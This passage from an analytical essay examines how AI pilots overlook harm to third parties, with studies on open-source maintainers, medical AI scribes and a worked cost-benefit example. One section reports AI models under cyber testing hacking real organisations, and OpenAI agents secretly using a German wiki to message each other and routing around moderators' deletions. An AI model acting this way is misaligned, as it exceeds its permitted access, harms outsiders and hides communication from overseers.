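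But withdrawing a licence does not undo a missed diagnosis or retrieve a leaked record. Harm can also grow much faster than the number of users. Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of 10 changes a day and receives 5, at random times. In the simplest queueing model, each change spends an average of 1/(10 − 5) = 0.2 working days in review, including the wait. If a tenth of the engineers double their output in a pilot, 5.5 changes arrive each day and the average rises to 0.22 days, too small a change to notice. If all the engineers double their output after a rollout, 10 changes arrive each day and the backlog grows without limit. The pilot would have measured the gain per user correctly but shown almost no sign of the backlog.

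The organisation could measure effects on third parties during the rollout, which is reasonable as long as the rollout is gradual and some people still lack the tool. At the company that He and colleagues studied, only 36 developers were working without AI after the last model release they examined, so the researchers had few people to compare AI users with.

Some good evidence supports the premise that an organisation suffers for the harm it causes. A company that hurts people can lose customers, contracts and lawsuits, so it has a financial reason to avoid doing so whether or not a pilot measures the harm. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined 40 announcements between 2001 and 2011 that a listed company had broken British financial rules. It estimated that the loss of reputation, as reflected in share prices, was nearly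 nine times the fines.

However, the loss was confined to companies that had wronged their own customers or investors. In those 26 cases, share prices fell by an average of 2.6% over three days, after allowing for movements in the market. In the other 14 cases, the victims did not trade with the company, as when a company had failed to guard against money laundering. Share prices in those 14 cases rose by 0.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

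Armour and colleagues had expected this difference because customers and investors can demand better terms or go elsewhere, while strangers do no business with the firm that they could withdraw. The third parties affected by an AI pilot can include a firm's paying customers, who can usually put this kind of pressure on the firm. Bystanders and volunteers who maintain free software are much less able to, and a benefit claimant cannot take their claim to a rival department. Fourteen financial cases is a small sample, but the reasoning applies well beyond finance.

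The law could make up for this. In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo argued that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties, and they took later fines for misconduct in the LIBOR and currency markets as a sign that this had begun. But a penalty depends on someone noticing the harm, tracing it to the organisation and pursuing the case. Even a successful lawsuit may come years after the decision to expand.

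People often check AI output before it reaches the outside world. A doctor signs the letter, a reviewer reads the code, and a claimant can appeal against a decision. Many of these checks predate the AI system, and they probably find errors better than a survey would. The small fall in the share of reverts at He and colleagues' company is consistent with this.

A pilot can weaken the checks it relies on. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most of the code reviewers surveyed reported that AI had increased the number of pull requests and that low-effort submissions from newcomers were adding to the pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, warns that such pressure can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. It also describes StrongDM, a company whose instructions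 to its AI agents forbid human review of code.

AI reviewers may be at least as good as the people they replace, but researchers are only beginning to evaluate them, as He and colleagues note. An organisation that wants to rely on them could plant known errors and compare how many its checks catch before and during the pilot. This would take a modest amount of extra work, but it would measure more than the effects on users.

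The case for measuring only users is strongest for a small trial of a tool whose output stays within the team. It is weak when the output goes to people who have no choice about dealing with the organisation and who rely on an overworked employee to catch mistakes.

### Does unmeasured harm get any weight?

Some people would go further and argue that whatever a pilot does not measure gets no weight in the decision to expand, because managers decide based on the pilot's results and treat uncounted harm as zero. In the formula for net benefit, omitting people from the data has the same effect as setting sᵢ to 0 for them, so they lose their standing even though nobody has argued that they should.

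The best evidence for this comes from psychology. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In one of them, 1,000 people chose between a cheaper hotel and one with a better rating. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, while the other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. In the first group, 51.6% chose the better-rated hotel, compared with 33.0% in the second.

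The same thing happened when participants chose an employee to promote or a public works project, and in some experiments with real money at stake. Chang and colleagues attribute it partly to numbers being easier to compare. People who were less comfortable with numbers were less susceptible, so people who approve budgets may be more susceptible if they tend to like numbers.

These results show that people give less weight to what lacks a number, not that they ignore it. A third of participants still picked the better-rated hotel when they had to judge its rating from stars. Managers also learn things from lawyers, unions and angry customers that are not in the pilot's results, and some have professional duties to the people their organisation serves. An evaluation can also name a risk without measuring it, as DWP's did with inappropriate decisions.

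On the other hand, everyone in the experiments could see both the price and the rating, whereas a pilot report that covers only users may not mention third parties at all. A manager cannot weigh a harm that nobody has mentioned, so "no weight" is close to the truth in that case, though it is too strong when the report describes the harm in words.

Counting third-party harm badly can also mislead. A hospital that counts complaints because they are easy to count might overlook a grave harm that led to only one. The same bias would then favour one kind of harm over another. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers*, an article about the experiments, passes on advice from Chang and colleagues that anyone who presents a choice but cannot put a number on one side should stress how large that side is. Evaluators who have looked for harms to third parties could describe the worst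 case they found next to the hours saved in the pilot report.

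## Costs recorded outside the user group

Researchers and companies have recorded harms to third parties in open-source software, medicine and the testing of new AI models. The software studies concern everyday use of AI tools. The medical studies include real pilots, but few of them measured patient outcomes. The model tests are the clearest examples of internal trials harming outsiders.

### Volunteer software maintainers

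Open-source maintainers, many of them unpaid, decide which proposed changes (pull requests) go into the software. AI has made pull requests much easier to write, but a maintainer still has to read each one.

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the extra load. The title compares low-quality AI output ("slop") to a DDoS attack, which knocks out a website by flooding it with traffic. Afroz and colleagues first read 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit threads and 13 threads from a mailing list for open-source mentors. One mentor complained of doing "free work for robots to validate their code". They then collected about 1.2 million pull requests and 0.8 million issues (bug reports and requests) from 2023 to 2025 across 294 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub.

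AI tools reached contributors everywhere at about the same time, so there was no untouched group of projects to compare with. Afroz and colleagues used the projects' own past instead, with a method called Bayesian structural time series. In its simplest form, the model is

pull requestsₜ = levelₜ + noiseₜ

levelₜ₊₁ = levelₜ + changeₜ

where t is the week, the noise averages out over time and the level drifts slowly. They fitted the model to 2023 and 2024, forecast each week of 2025 as though nothing new had happened, and took the gap between the forecast and the real figures as the effect of AI.

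| Contributors | Extra pull requests per week | Change in number | Change in share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 520 | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| More than one contribution to the project | 497 | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| Only one contribution | 25 | +5.8% | −18.2% |

The acceptance rate for one-time contributors fell by about nine percentage points, from roughly half to two-fifths. But these contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests each week. Repeat contributors sent nearly all the rest, which does not fit the common complaint that the increase comes from people who contribute once and never return. The overall acceptance rate fell by less than the rate in either group, probably because each figure comes from a separate forecast.

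The total is about 27,000 pull requests over the year, or fewer than two a week per project. Some projects had far more. Kibana, Elastic's data-visualisation tool, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That rise of 181 is about a third as large as the weekly estimate for all 294 projects together, although the two figures have different baselines. Elastic employs many of Kibana's developers, so salaried staff probably did some of the extra reviewing.

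The method's main weakness is that it treats all of 2025 as the intervention. Anything that made 2025 different from the forecast, including growth in GitHub's membership, counts as an effect of AI. Afroz and colleagues also could not observe who had used AI. Some contributors were already using it in 2023 and 2024, so the forecast includes part of the effect, which would make the estimate too low.

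To check the method, they pretended that the change had come in January 2024. They found no effect on pull requests, which is reassuring because steady growth would probably have shown up as an effect. They did find an effect on issues, so their results for issues are much less reliable. They ran this check only on the totals, not on the 18% fall for one-time contributors, which is the study's most striking number.

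A lower acceptance rate can mean that submissions got worse or that maintainers got stricter. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 71% said they were likely to close submissions with obvious warning signs without reviewing them, and 34% said they were likely to bring in more people to help sort submissions. Closing submissions unread saves time, but it can also harm third parties such as newcomers whose careful, handwritten changes are rejected.

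The study counts submissions but does not estimate the hours they took. One case it cites gives some idea of the work. The volunteers behind cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, used to pay people who reported security flaws. About one report in six was valid until AI-generated reports lowered that to one in twenty or thirty. The maintainers then had to read three to five times as many reports to find each real flaw, and they ended the scheme in January 2026 after six years.

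### What maintainers themselves call slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, relied on maintainers' own judgement to identify AI slop. They searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests whose titles or labels contained words such as "slop". After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

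Maintainers flagged very few submissions before the autumn of 2025, but by the summer of 2026 they were flagging more than 300 a month. Two of the 76 projects accounted for about 42% of the flagged submissions, and the median project had between four and five. Maintainers or bots closed nearly all of these submissions without accepting them, half of them within about six hours. Only 14% of the submitters had said at the start that they used AI.

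The other 9,924 projects may also have had the problem, because the search misses bad submissions that maintainers closed without labelling. Raskin and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. The count also includes some false positives, since maintainers may have mistaken a beginner's poor work for AI output. In 117 cases, the only reason a maintainer gave was that the change looked AI-generated. About 4% of submitters protested, though others with grounds to do so may have left instead.

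In 2025, maintainers in Raskin and colleagues' 10,000 projects flagged at most about 140 pull requests, while Afroz and colleagues estimate 27,000 extra pull requests in 294 projects. The studies use different samples and definitions, but I don't expect that to explain the whole gap. Most bad submissions probably go unlabelled, and many of the extra ones were probably useful. We can't tell from these numbers how many hours maintainers wasted.

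### When maintainers get an AI reviewer

Projects can also use AI to review the extra code. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied what happened after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. They followed 2,591 maintainers of Python projects for two years. The AI reviewer appeared in the work of 689 of them, at different times. The researchers compared the change in each of these maintainers' workloads with the change for maintainers the reviewer had not yet reached.

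Maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests after the AI reviewer was introduced, with 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month and then fell below the comparison group's level. Pull requests from bots, mostly simple programs that do routine updates, kept rising. Human-written pull requests that the AI had reviewed went through slightly faster, but bot-written ones took longer.

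The extra work was small in absolute terms for most people. The study's averages, which are of logarithms, imply that a typical maintainer in the sample reviewed between one and two pull requests a month. At that rate, a 10% increase is roughly one extra review every seven months. A maintainer of a busy project would have many more.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. The AI reviewer appears only when someone requests it on a pull request, and a maintainer with a sudden rush of work has a good reason to try it. Maintainers who handle more pull requests are also more likely to encounter the AI in at least one. Xu and colleagues exclude each maintainer's first AI-reviewed pull request to reduce this bias, but a rush that lasted a month would still distort the result.

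Some of these maintainers chose the AI reviewer and were its users, while others were affected third parties because someone else had turned it on for their project. The study does not separate the two groups. Its results still suggest that giving AI to the people who do the checking may not relieve them, although it seemed to at the software company that let AI take over much of its code review.

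All of these studies measure general use of AI. The researchers could not tell whether a pull request came from a student, a hobbyist or an engineer in a company's pilot. A company whose engineers send AI-written changes to outside projects during a pilot would add to the same burden, but these studies do not show how often that happens.

### Faults that reach customers

Customers who run the software are harmed in a different way if AI-written code fails after release. Afroz and colleagues cite a report by CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, which found 1.7 times as many problems in AI-generated pull requests as in human ones. Those problems turned up during review, so the figure measures what reviewers have to catch rather than harm to customers.

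*State of AI-assisted Software Development*, the 2025 report from Google's software delivery research programme DORA, came closer to measuring these costs. It surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that teams that used more AI delivered more software, but their releases were also less stable, with more of them needing urgent repairs or unplanned follow-up work. This is a correlation in development teams' self-reports. The survey covered general AI use rather than pilots specifically, and it did not ask customers how much failed releases had harmed them.

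### Patients whose doctors use AI to take notes

Health systems have tested AI note-taking tools, or AI scribes, more rigorously than most organisations test office software. Several of the studies published in 2025 were pilots, with a limited number of clinicians and a fixed period.

Three studies of AI scribes mainly measured outcomes for clinicians. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual practice for two months. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes relative to the comparison group, while those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no clear change. Olson and colleagues surveyed 263 clinicians at six American health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, though the study had no comparison group. Afshar and colleagues randomised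 when 66 clinicians received a scribe, and also focused on burnout and professional fulfilment.

Lukac and colleagues asked the doctors about mistakes. The doctors said that clinically significant inaccuracies happened occasionally, and they reported one mild adverse event in roughly 15,000 visits with the scribes, which is fairly good news. But doctors can report only the mistakes they notice, and they can usually correct those before signing the note, so the mistakes most likely to hurt a patient are missing from their reports.

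The trial was also too small to rule out rare harm. If n independent visits produce no serious injuries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 15,000 visits, that is one in 5,000. Even at half that rate, a health system with a million visits a year would have 100 serious injuries, and a trial of this size would have none about 22% of the time. There is no particular reason to think the true rate is so high.

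Palm and colleagues measured invented content in a 2025 paper in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*. Doctors and an AI scribe each wrote notes from the same 97 recorded consultations, and specialists compared the notes without knowing which was which. They found invented content in 31% of the AI's notes and 20% of the doctors'. They rated the doctors' notes very slightly higher for quality but preferred the AI's notes more often.

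The doctors' 20% matters because a pilot that counts only the AI's errors would blame it for some that would have happened anyway. The relevant difference is 11 notes in every 100, but patients may experience a different one, because the AI's notes were drafts that no doctor had corrected and the doctors worked from a recording of a consultation they had not attended.

Errors may also affect some patients more than others. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's speech-to-text system, Whisper, and found that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often when recordings contained long silences, which are common in the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The study did not test a medical scribe, and speech recognition has improved since, but it shows how an average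 across all patients could hide a problem for a small group.

A few organisations have asked patients what they think. The Permanente Medical Group in California had used AI scribes in more than 2.5 million consultations, far more than a small pilot, when Tierney and colleagues reviewed the programme in *NEJM Catalyst* in 2025. Of the patients the group surveyed, 47% said their doctor had spent less time looking at the screen, and 56% said the scribe had improved the visit. A measure of doctors' time would have missed these benefits to third parties.

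Patients can say whether the doctor looked at them, but they are much less able to say whether the note left out an allergy, unless they read it and know what should be there. The effect of scribes on patients' health therefore remains largely unmeasured, although the evidence is favourable for clinicians and mildly favourable for patients' experience.

### Outside organisations that models entered during tests

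AI developers test how well a new model can hack before deciding whether to release it and with what safeguards. Such a test is an internal pilot whose users are the developer's researchers and the firms that help them. The models are supposed to attack made-up targets with no route to the internet, so no third party should be affected. But in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had entered the systems of real organisations.

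Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the victim in OpenAI's case and detected the intrusion itself in the week of 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, such as passwords and keys. The company did not yet know whose AI was responsible. Its staff worked around the clock to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their own access tokens, which created a little work for people even further from the test.

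On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had caused the intrusion during an internal test. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies spoke.

OpenAI published a fuller technical report in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's first statement, written while the company was still investigating, was much less specific. OpenAI had its own records of what the models had done. An organisation that runs a test may know more about the damage than the people it harmed.

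The models had also reached a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and an account on a service that OpenAI did not name, according to Axios. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI linked four accounts on four outside services to the Hugging Face incident and a few more to other tests. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners. The update does not mention contacting the account holders.

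The harm was at least partly avoidable. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, more than two weeks before Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. About a month before the alert, an internal team had seen models reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledged that it could have responded earlier to some of these signs. Outsiders also benefited somewhat, because OpenAI told a software supplier about previously unknown flaws its models had found, which presumably made the supplier's other customers safer.

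The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the results. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so three organisations were affected in all, and as far as anyone knows, none of them noticed.

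The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months when the company began its review on 23 July. Anthropic identified all three incidents the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic was still trying to contact the third.

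Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500. As with the fraud-detection example in the UK guidance, the rate alone does not show how many people the tests harmed or how badly.

In one of the three incidents, a model's code ran on 15 outside systems, and the model then got further into the systems of a security company that owned one of them. Anthropic's total of three victim organisations includes that company but not the owners of the other 14 systems. Some of those owners may have suffered no damage, but their systems ran harmful code because of a test the owners knew nothing about.

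The known harm also grew on closer inspection. In July, Anthropic said that models had gained access to several hundred rows of data at the worst-affected organisation. In September, it added that a model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records there. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, found in records that its first search had missed. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model changed account settings and read personal information about a person connected with the organisation.

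Anthropic found this last incident in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. By September, it had notified all affected parties.

| Who was affected | Harm reported | Time until discovery | How they learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
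| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Internal data and credentials accessed, private code copied | Days | Detected the intrusion, then learned the source from OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Credentials or data taken, and records deleted at one | Up to three months | Anthropic contacted them |
| A fourth organisation and an individual (Anthropic) | Personal information read, account settings changed | About seven months | Anthropic contacted them |

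Of the organisations in the table, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed an intrusion before the developer contacted it. A developer that waited for complaints would have missed most of these cases. Almost everything known about the Anthropic incidents comes from Anthropic, which has not named the organisations, so outsiders cannot ask them what the clean-up cost. Hugging Face's disclosure does not include a figure for its costs.

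Outside testers can cause the same kind of harm. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes an OpenAI post about a test by Irregular, a security firm that also ran the tests in Anthropic's incidents. The test's made-up target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked that site.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had its own incident on 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, an AI agent took action against real people or organisations, with 19 actions in total. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during the test and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Monitoring a test as it runs can therefore shorten the harm from months to hours, although it did not prevent the harm in this case.

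### A wiki that OpenAI's agents took over

Besides companies with security teams, the affected parties included a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone could edit. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used the wiki for about two months to exchange messages about tests they were taking. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by pointing the others to a backup page.

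Reuters (2026) later reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication, in a way closer to spam than to hacking. The harm to any one site was probably minor compared with a break-in. But moderators, like open-source maintainers, have to clear up unwanted material that an AI system can produce very easily. In this case, though, the material came from a developer's own tests rather than from the general public.

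The researchers noticed that activity on the wiki stopped soon after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and they inferred that staff had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed the incident publicly only in September, after Reuters reported it. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and said it was developing one. The outside review of the Hugging Face breach would not have uncovered the wiki incident, because OpenAI had limited the review to roughly the week of the breach.

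## Putting third-party harm into the accounts

Harms to third parties are measured in many units, such as hours of unpaid review, errors in medical notes and stolen credentials. A manager deciding whether to extend a pilot has to weigh them against a figure for time saved. Externality accounting is one way to compare them. An analyst estimates the pilot's harms and benefits to people outside the organisation, in money where possible, and adds the result to the organisation's own gains and losses.

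Counting harm to outsiders is part of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. British government departments must follow the Treasury's rules for this analysis, currently set out in *The Green Book (2026)*, when they plan significant spending. Companies have no such duty, but they can follow the same steps.

### Building the account

1. List everyone the pilot could affect. The Treasury's categories are the organisation itself, other public bodies, households, businesses, and other bodies such as charities.
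2. Trace how each effect would reach them, compared with what would have happened without the pilot.
3. Estimate how many people each effect could reach, how likely it is and how severe it would be.
4. Put a value on it.
5. Add up the gains and losses of everyone with standing.
6. Show who gains and who loses.

For each harm, the third and fourth steps come down to one multiplication:

expected loss = people exposed × probability × severity × value per unit

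Severity is in natural units, such as hours lost per person.

An analyst is most likely to miss people while listing the parties and tracing the effects. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, suggest looking for externalities as a way to find whom a plan has left out. In their example, a company gives its staff time slots at the water cooler to shorten the queue. The queue shrinks, but people stop chatting there and work together less well. If f(x) is the cost of a plan x to the people it was designed for, Nokhiz and colleagues would have the planner minimise

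f(x) + γ × harm to others − δ × benefit to others

where γ and δ are weights that somebody has to choose. They also warn that economic methods are too narrow to capture feedback, in which one effect makes another worse.

The Treasury asks analysts to express effects in money if they can, in other numbers if they can't, and in words if no reliable number exists. It also asks them to correct for optimism by raising their cost estimates and lowering their benefit estimates in line with past forecasting errors.

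### A pilot with 500 engineers

Suppose a software company gives 500 engineers an AI coding assistant for a year. All the figures here are invented. Each engineer saves half an hour a day for 220 days, and an hour of their time is worth £50. But the assistant's code causes two extra outages, and in each one 40,000 customers lose an hour that they value at £15. Outside maintainers spend 1,500 unpaid hours reviewing AI-written changes that the engineers send them. The assistant also creates a 1% yearly chance of a data breach that would cost two million people £40 each.

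| Who gains or loses | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 500 × 0.5 hours × 220 days × £50 | +£2,750,000 |
| Customers | 2 outages × 40,000 × 1 hour × £15 | −£1,200,000 |
| Outside maintainers | 1,500 hours × £50 | −£75,000 |
| People whose data could leak | 1% × 2,000,000 × £40 | −£800,000 |
| Everyone | | +£675,000 |

The pilot is still worth having, though by about a quarter of what a survey of the engineers would suggest. At a 2% chance of a breach, the expected loss from it doubles to £1.6 million and the pilot loses £125,000 overall. The break-even chance is

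(£2,750,000 − £1,200,000 − £75,000) ÷ £80,000,000 ≈ 1.84%

The Treasury calls such a figure a switching value and expects analysts to calculate switching values at least for their preferred option.

Whether this pilot does more good than harm therefore depends on whether the yearly chance of a breach is nearer 1% or 2%. User metrics can't show which, because the engineers know how long their work took but not how likely a breach is. Waiting for a breach would not help much either. A three-month trial would pass without one about 99.7% of the time if the yearly chance were 1%, and about 99.5% of the time if it were 2%. By the same rule of thumb that applies to rare injuries from AI scribes, the company would need about 163 years without a breach to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 1.84%. Security tests, near misses and the records of similar companies are more promising sources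 of evidence.

The most likely number of breaches in any year is zero, so an analyst who entered the most likely outcome would put the cost of breaches at zero. The expected value includes that cost, but no single year's result will match it. The pilot gains £1.475 million in 99 years out of 100 and loses about £78.5 million in the other. The Treasury cautions that the usual ranges around an estimate often fail to capture such tail risks, so a pilot report should give the size of the worst case as well as the average.

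The result still depends on the user metric. With everything else unchanged, the pilot breaks even at about 23 minutes saved per engineer per day. It would lose about £333,000 at the 19 minutes that DWP estimated for its office staff, and gain about £308,000 at the 26 minutes in the cross-government trial. The first row also assumes that engineers use all the saved time for useful work. If they used only half of it that way, the pilot would lose £700,000. The example leaves out licence fees and the company's own cost of repairing the outages, which would make the result worse, and any faster improvements for customers, which would make it better.

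The rows can also affect each other, as Nokhiz and colleagues warn. Suppose the unpaid reviewing wears maintainers out, they miss more security flaws, and the chance of a breach rises from 1% to 1.1%. That adds £80,000 to the expected loss, which is more than the value of the reviewing.

### When one firm's loss is another's gain

Suppose the assistant also helps the company improve its product, and a rival loses £300,000 in profit because its customers switch. That £300,000 goes to the company as profit or to customers as lower prices and better service, so the total is roughly unchanged and the account leaves out the rival's loss. Economists call an effect that works only through prices or sales a pecuniary externality. Counting the rival's loss without the matching gain would make almost any improvement look harmful, with or without AI. An outage is different because customers lose hours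 that nobody else gains.

The exclusion has limits. If the rival closes and the company then raises its prices, some buyers will go without the product, and nobody gains what they lose. If an AI system under test breaks into the rival's servers, the damage is a real loss even though a rival bears it. Financial losses and gains of equal size may also not cancel out in their effects on people's well-being when people cannot insure themselves or borrow. A freelance translator who loses her only client to a pilot may suffer far more than the client's shareholders benefit.

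The two kinds of effect can be hard to tell apart. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss higher electricity bills near data centres as a likely externality of AI. To the extent that bills rise because more buyers compete for the same power, the effect is pecuniary, and generators gain what residents lose. But Faivre and Cen also describe utilities that build capacity for data centres that then use less power than expected. Regulators may let the utility spread the cost over all its customers, including residents. The unneeded equipment is a real waste of resources, so it belongs in the account.

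### Could the winners compensate the losers?

A positive total means that the winners gain more than the losers lose. Economists in the 1930s disputed whether that makes a change an improvement. Roy Harrod took the example of Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had benefited landlords by restricting grain imports. He argued that one could say the community had gained more than the landlords lost only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins thought economists had no grounds for doing that. As the encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics* recounts, Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that the comparison was unnecessary, because a change was an improvement if the winners could more than compensate the losers. John Hicks developed the idea in the same year, and it became the Kaldor-Hicks test.

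If the chance of a breach is 1%, the 500-engineer pilot passes the test, because the company could pay £2,075,000 to cover everyone's expected losses and still be £675,000 better off. But the test does not require the company to pay anyone, so a pilot can pass even if the maintainers are not paid for their work.

Vilfredo Pareto would have objected to this, because in 1894 he thought compensation should matter to economic policy only if somebody actually pays it (Kemp and Pezanis-Christou, 1999). Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, concluded that Kaldor's test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency. On that reading, a pilot can pass the test and still be unfair.

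Defenders of the test reply that a government carries out thousands of projects, so most people who lose from one will gain from others. They add that taxes and benefits are a cheaper way to help the poor than altering every project. This defence is reasonable for a national government but much weaker for a company, because a maintainer in another country has no particular reason to expect to gain from the company's next pilot.

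Compensation may also be impossible when people need it. Before a breach, each of the two million people bears a risk worth 40p, which would cost more than 40p to pay out. After a breach, the company would owe £80 million, or 29 years of its gains from the assistant. If it went bankrupt before paying, the compensation would remain theoretical unless it had bought enough insurance.

### Pricing risks to life and privacy

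Analysts can price an hour of reviewing at what it would cost to hire someone to do it. For risks to life, the Treasury uses the value of a prevented fatality. For example, if a million people would each pay an illustrative £2 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. The £2 million is the price of many small reductions in risk, not what a particular person would accept in exchange for dying.

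One objection is that willingness to pay depends on wealth, as the textbook chapter *Standing and Perspective in CBA* points out. Infants cannot express a preference. The Treasury responds by using averages from representative samples, so that a poor patient's safety counts as much as a rich one's. It also says the figures are unsuitable for emergencies and rescues. A hospital that knows its AI scribe has dropped an allergy from a particular patient's notes should correct the notes without working out whether doing so is worth the money.

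The Treasury argues for using a price because leaving safety out would in effect value it at zero. It also discounts effects on life and health more slowly than other effects, at 1.5% a year. A £1,000 injury in fifty years' time would count as about £475 today, compared with about £180 at a constant 3.5%.

Loss of privacy is harder to account for. Faivre and Cen note that it is hard to value, that the people affected may be hard to identify, and that the harm often stays hidden until somebody exposes or misuses the data. The £40 in the example might cover the time people spend changing passwords and the money they lose to fraud, but probably not the distress of having a medical history made public. It is also an average, so it could mean that 2,000 people would lose £40,000 each and everyone else would lose nothing.

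The Treasury generally trusts what people do over what they say in surveys, which it considers prone to bias and inconsistency. But behaviour may also be a poor guide to the value of privacy, because people rarely know what they are giving up when they agree to share data. An analyst who distrusts every available price can work backwards from the pilot's gain before any deduction for a breach, which is £1.475 million, or about 74p for each of the two million people. Managers can then ask whether those people would accept the extra risk for 74p a year, which is easier to discuss than the value of privacy in general.

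### Losses to poorer people

A loss of £100 usually hurts a poor household more than a rich one. The Treasury lets analysts reflect this with a distributional weight:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

The incomes are adjusted for household size. The exponent measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises, and is estimated from international research. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.46, so a £100 loss counts as roughly £246.

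Much smaller differences in income can change the result of the pilot with 500 engineers. Suppose the customers and the people whose data could leak have a median income 20% below the national median. Weighting their combined losses by 1.34 raises them from £2 million to £2.67 million and cuts the net gain from £675,000 to about £2,000. The analyst should weight the company's gain too. If it goes to shareholders with above-average incomes, it counts for less than its cash value and the pilot makes a weighted loss.

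The weights are open to dispute, since a slightly different exponent or income estimate would raise or lower the result. Some economists would rather handle redistribution through the tax system than through individual projects. The Treasury requires analysts who use weights to show the unweighted figures as well, so readers can see how much the weights change the result.

An analysis without explicit weights can still favour richer people through its prices. In the example, an engineer's hour counts for £50 and a customer's for £15. The values differ because the company pays £50 for an hour of work, while a customer may do something else during an outage. But if the customers are businesses whose staff sit idle, £15 is probably too low. The pilot makes a loss once a customer's hour is worth more than about £23, and at £50 it loses more than £2 million.

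### Double counting and false precision

Suppose the company pays its customers £1.2 million in compensation for the outages. Subtracting both the payment and the customers' lost hours from the company's gain would count one harm twice, because the payment moves the loss from customers to the company without adding to it. The Treasury treats payments such as fines and grants similarly. Analysts can enter them as a cost to one side and an equal benefit to the other, or leave them out of the total, but they must include them when showing who gains and who loses.

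Benefits are just as easy to count twice. If the engineers use their saved half hour to write new features, the account can include the value of the time or the value of the features, but not both.

The ratio of benefit to cost also depends on how the company classifies the outages. If it counts them as a cost, it divides its £2.75 million benefit by £2.075 million of harm and reports £1.33 of benefit for every £1 of cost. If it treats them as a reduction in the benefit, it divides £1.55 million by £875,000 and reports £1.77. The net gain is £675,000 either way, so it is the safer figure to publish.

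That figure still looks far more exact than it is. If the company knows only that the chance of a breach is between 0.2% and 3%, the result could be anything from a gain of £1.3 million to a loss of £925,000. A single number could give managers false confidence, especially since people tend to give numbers more weight than words.

Economists can reply that managers have to decide anyway. If they extend this pilot because it does more good than harm, they are implicitly assuming that the chance of a breach is below 1.84%. Managers can't learn the true chance from the calculation, but they can learn which number to investigate and how accurately they need to know it. This is a good reply as long as the report presents the range and the switching value prominently, rather than £675,000 alone.

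### Harms that money may not offset

The most fundamental objection is that some harms violate people's rights, and no gain to others makes that acceptable. At £50 an hour and £2 million per prevented fatality, 40,000 hours of saved staff time would offset one expected death. The 500 engineers save that in under nine months. Many people would find this comparison repugnant no matter how carefully the analyst chose the prices.

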